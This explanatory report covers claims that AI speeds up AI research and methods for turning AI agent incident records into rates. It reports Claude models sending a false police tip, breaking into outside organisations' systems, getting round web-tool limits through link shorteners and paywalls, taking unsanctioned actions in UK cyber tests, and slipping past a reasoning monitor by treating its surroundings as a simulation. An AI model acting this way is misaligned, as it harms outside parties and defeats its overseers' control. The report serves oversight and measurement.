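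Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that the same doubling would require a much larger gain in researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment. Models also improve through more training compute, which researchers do not produce, so Cotra estimates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If better software depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, researchers' output must rise by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find.

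Anthropic's staff reported a similar number in informal polls, feeling about 12 times faster on average with the company's best internal model. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence because employees voted with emoji reactions in a chat program. An earlier claim of a fourfold gain was ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took it to mean that AI was as useful as four hours of work for every hour worked, including meetings and thinking, and considered that very unlikely.

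| Figure for Anthropic | What it measures | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 times | Employees' own sense of their speed | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
| 8 times | Code merged per contributor per day | Anthropic |
| About 2.5 times | A researcher's output, inferred from the amount of code | Kwa |
| 1.9 times | Rate of improvement on a benchmark index | METR |

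## Keeping incident records and turning them into rates

Companies also publish accounts of what their agents have done wrong. To use these accounts to work out how often an agent causes harm, a reader needs a count of the harmful events and a measure of how much people used the agent.

An incident is an event in which an agent's action causes harm or breaks a limit set by the people responsible for the agent. A near miss is an event that would have become an incident if something had not stopped it. If the support agent refunds the wrong person, that is an incident once the money goes out and a near miss if an employee cancels the payment first. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured in units such as tasks, hours or actions. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. The division is needed because the same five wrong payments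 would be a serious problem in 1,000 refunds but might be fewer than the staff would make in a million.

### From an event to a statistic

Somebody has to notice an incident, report it, classify it and count it, and cases drop out at each step. Suppose the support agent sends 100 refunds to the wrong people in a year. Customers and staff notice 50 of them. Staff fix 20 of those on the spot without telling anyone, so 30 reach the incident log. A supervisor excludes 10 of the logged cases after deciding that the customers were at fault for giving old account numbers. An analyst then merges six cases with the same cause into one, which leaves 15 incidents in the firm's annual count.

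A case from Philadelphia shows how an event can go unnoticed. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on a police website about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records listed the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

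The spam label prevented most of the possible harm, but it also kept the tip from investigators who might have noticed something odd about it. That left only Anthropic to find the event in its own transcripts (records of what a model did during a run). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has not published when it found the tip, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from detection and how much from reporting.

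The tip is also hard to classify. It did not mislead an investigation, and the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. Under the definition above, the tip would count as a near miss or not count at all. Anthropic disclosed it anyway, as a sensitive form that the model should not have submitted. A firm could cover such cases by including in its definition actions that the people responsible would have prohibited if they had thought of them.

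### Why a count can rise

The number of incidents in a log is roughly the exposure (such as the number of tasks handled) multiplied by the true incident rate and by the share of incidents that somebody notices and records. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks in the first quarter and causes one incident per 1,000 tasks. The firm records 30% of those incidents, so it logs three. In the second quarter the agent handles 20,000 tasks, an update halves its true incident rate, and better monitoring raises the recorded share to 60%. The firm now logs six incidents, twice as many, even though the agent causes half as many per task.

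Better detection explains many of the disclosures in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Representative Casar, Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days later. It found three cases of unauthorized access to outside organizations, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April. In August it found a fourth, from January.

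The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists cases from Anthropic's first disclosure as separate incidents and dates them July 30, the day Anthropic published it. Plotting the cases by that date shows a sudden surge, although the events were spread over months. Researchers studying trends in such a collection should look up when each event happened and treat the most recent months as incomplete.

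### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure

The Philadelphia tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. The company grouped Claude's actions into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

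Most of the cases came from the transcript review that began in July. Anthropic started with cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks a test system and should have no internet access. It then extended the review to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately allow access. It first looked for events as severe as the earlier break-ins, found none, and then looked for milder ones. As of October, it was still scanning a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts and its internal use of Claude.

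Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs in which the behavior appeared. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from the disclosure or compare it with a later one. The "4" in Rijo's headline is a count of categories, each of which could contain one case or hundreds. The disclosure is good evidence that these kinds of action happen and that Claude tends to work around an obstacle when it can't finish a task, but it doesn't show how often these actions occur.

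Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It also began changing its training to make the behavior less likely. It reported that the new monitoring tools blocked every case it had described. That is a sensible first test, but it covers only cases Anthropic had already found, and the tools may do worse on kinds of action that nobody has thought to look for.

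These changes will make the next count hard to interpret. With the internet switched off, internal evaluations can't cause incidents on real websites, so the number of those incidents should fall to about zero even if the model's tendencies stay the same. The wider search of old transcripts, however, will raise the count. The count will also depend on whether blocked actions are recorded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, and that in August it added a program that stops a suspicious action before it takes effect. Each correctly blocked action is a near miss. A log of only completed actions would show fewer incidents even if the model attempted as many as before.

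### The same company, very different rates

Anthropic did publish exposure figures for its more serious incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. According to Android Authority, the three incidents took place in six of those runs, because one incident involved four runs against the same target. The table also includes the later, wider search and tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models.

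| What was counted | Exposure | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents, first search | 141,006 runs | 2.1 |
| 6 runs involved in those incidents | 141,006 runs | 4.3 |
| 4 incidents, wider search | About 481 million transcripts | 0.0008 |
| 9 runs with unsanctioned actions, UK tests | 43 runs | 20,930 |
| Actions on real websites, October disclosure | Not published | Unknown |

The rate from the wider search is about 2,500 times lower than the rate from the first search, even though the number of incidents rose, because the denominator grew far more. After finding that the first search had missed some transcripts with internet access, Anthropic deliberately widened the search to include training runs, the logs of secondary agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. In many of these, an attack on an outside system was impossible or very unlikely. An initial scan flagged 9.2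 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Even 9.2 million would overstate exposure, since a transcript can mention a web address that the model could not reach.

The UK figure is at the other extreme. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organizations, in nine of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 35%. The testers had given the model a hacking exercise and internet access, and had disabled its cybersecurity safeguards. They also counted unsanctioned actions, a broader category than unauthorized access. The 21% is a useful estimate for that model in that exercise, but it is little help in estimating how often the model would take such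 actions in ordinary work, such as sorting a customer's invoices.

None of these rates describes ordinary use. To calculate one that does, a firm should divide its own agent's incidents by the number of tasks in which the incident could have occurred. For wrong refunds, that means dividing by refunds issued rather than messages answered.

### Who keeps the records

A company's own logs are the most complete source because they include events nobody complained about and record how much the agents were used. But the company decides what to search for, what to call an incident and what to publish.

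Anyone can consult public collections of incidents, but they include only cases that become publicly known. People submit cases to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group the reports about each one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers cases automatically from news articles. The OECD separates incidents, which have led to harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, a distinction similar to the one between incidents and near misses. Both collections show what kinds of things go wrong, but they can't supply rates because they don't record the tasks that went smoothly. Their totals also rise when journalists take more interest in AI.

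Legal duties could fill some of the gaps. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

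California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the qualifying events involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so the false tip in Philadelphia would not have qualified. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a report can be on time even if nobody noticed the incident for three months.

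Neither law requires a company to publish how much people use its agents, so even full compliance would produce a list of severe cases without the usage data needed to calculate a rate.

The Commission's first inquiries under these powers concern the summer break-ins. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about agents that had left test environments and gained access to outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any EU-based organizations.

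As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that proceedings could begin in December or January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing, since it exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption applies, the EU's reporting duty would not cover the kind of event that led to the year's most serious disclosures.

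### What no incidents can prove

Many firms will have an empty incident log, which they can still use to estimate an upper limit on their agent's incident rate. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks without an incident. If its true incident rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tasks, or 3 in 10,000 in this example. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

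At a rate of 3 incidents per 10,000 tasks, an agent that handles a million tasks a year would cause 300 incidents. Having no incidents in 10,000 tasks rules out a much higher rate, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe enough for a million tasks. One incident instead of none would have made less difference than it seems, raising the upper limit on the rate only to about 4.7 in 10,000.

The calculation assumes the firm would have noticed every incident. If it would have noticed only 30%, the 10,000 tasks provide as much evidence as 3,000 fully monitored ones. The upper limit rises to 3/3,000, or 10 in 10,000.

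It also assumes that every task carried the same risk. If only 500 of the 10,000 tasks involved a refund, the limit for wrong refunds is 3 in 500, or 60 in 10,000 refunds. If the firm detects only 30% of wrong refunds, the limit rises to 200 in 10,000. The tasks also have to resemble future ones. A new model, a new tool or a change in the refund policy can introduce faults that the old tasks could not have revealed, so the firm should restart its count after a large change.

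### Estimating how many incidents go unnoticed

The 30% in this example is invented, and few firms know what share of incidents their reviewers catch. A firm could estimate it by planting fake incidents, such as 50 wrong refunds with the payments disabled, in the records its reviewers check. If the reviewers find 15, the estimate is 30%, with a confidence interval from about 19% to 44%. A cautious firm would use the lower end, which raises the limit after 10,000 clean tasks to about 16 in 10,000. The planted cases must be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult because the people who plant them can only include the kinds of errors they have thought of.

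Another method estimates the total number of incidents by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose customer complaints reveal 20 wrong refunds, a random audit reveals 15, and 5 cases appear in both. The audit found 5 of the 20 cases from the complaints, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all cases, there were about 60 in total (15 × 4). The firm knows of 30 different cases, so it has missed about half. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The estimate is too low when both methods tend to find the same obvious cases.

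Anthropic's wider search, which served partly as a check of this kind, covered 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about incidents as noticeable as those four, in which a model worked for roughly 10 hours or more. It is weaker evidence about less noticeable ones, which both searches might have missed for the same reasons.

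Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which the company considered the most worrying. The model's reasoning treated its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. If monitors miss the incidents with the most misleading reasoning, correcting the count by the average detection rate will still undercount those incidents.

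### Exposure from usage data

Outsiders who want to estimate rates for agents in general need to know how much people use them. Companies have begun to publish usage data, but mostly as percentages rather than totals. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify a large sample of the actions that customers' agents took through its API. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

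This share helps a firm choose a denominator. If the support agent takes 10,000 actions without an incident and 0.8% of them are irreversible, only 80 actions could have caused irreversible harm. The upper limit on the incident rate for those actions is nearly 4%. But the share isn't enough to turn a list of public incidents into a rate. Anthropic would have to publish the total number of actions for the same period, broken down by type of task and level of permission.

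The number of users would be a poor substitute for agent hours as the denominator of an incident rate, because each user can run more and more agents. If agent hours per user doubled and the risk per hour stayed the same, incidents per user would double.

### What driverless cars add

Incident measurement is more developed for driverless cars. Exposure is measured in miles driven, and police records provide a baseline for human drivers. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. They do not require mileage in the same reports, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its own mileage.

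Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared the company's crash rates with a human benchmark in a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The paper covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths than the benchmark. The confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare even over that distance.

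Estimating the human crash rate takes as much work as counting Waymo's crashes. City streets have more crashes per mile than motorways, so the researchers used human crashes from the same areas and types of road. They also had to allow for crashes that drivers never report to the police. US regulators estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which means the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one (1/0.68).

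In an earlier comparison by the same group, the size of Waymo's advantage depended on which crashes were counted and on this correction for unrecorded crashes. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 0.6 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of roughly 80%. Without the correction, the human rate would have been about 1.9 and the reduction about 68%. For all crashes reported to the police, with or without injuries, the reduction was 55%.

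Parts of this comparison are still disputed. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment, and a city might reasonably expect a new taxi service to do better than that. Waymo's mileage also includes trips with nobody in the car to injure, and Waymo's staff chose the methods. Researchers at the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, they found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so old cars explain little of the gap.

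Deaths are too rare for any of these comparisons to show whether death rates differ. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The figure again follows from the rule of three, because human drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles.

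AI agents have no agreed unit of exposure comparable to miles driven in car crash rates. One task may be a password reset and another a transfer of a customer's savings, so a rate per task means little unless the firm groups tasks by what could go wrong. There is usually no human baseline either. Few support desks know how often their own staff send a refund to the wrong person, and they may start looking for such errors only after they deploy an agent. If a desk audits only the agent, the agent will probably look worse than the staff, because staff errors were not being counted. The desk should therefore have auditors check random samples of refunds by both staff and the agent, without knowing who issued each one, though comparing two rare error rates takes large samples.
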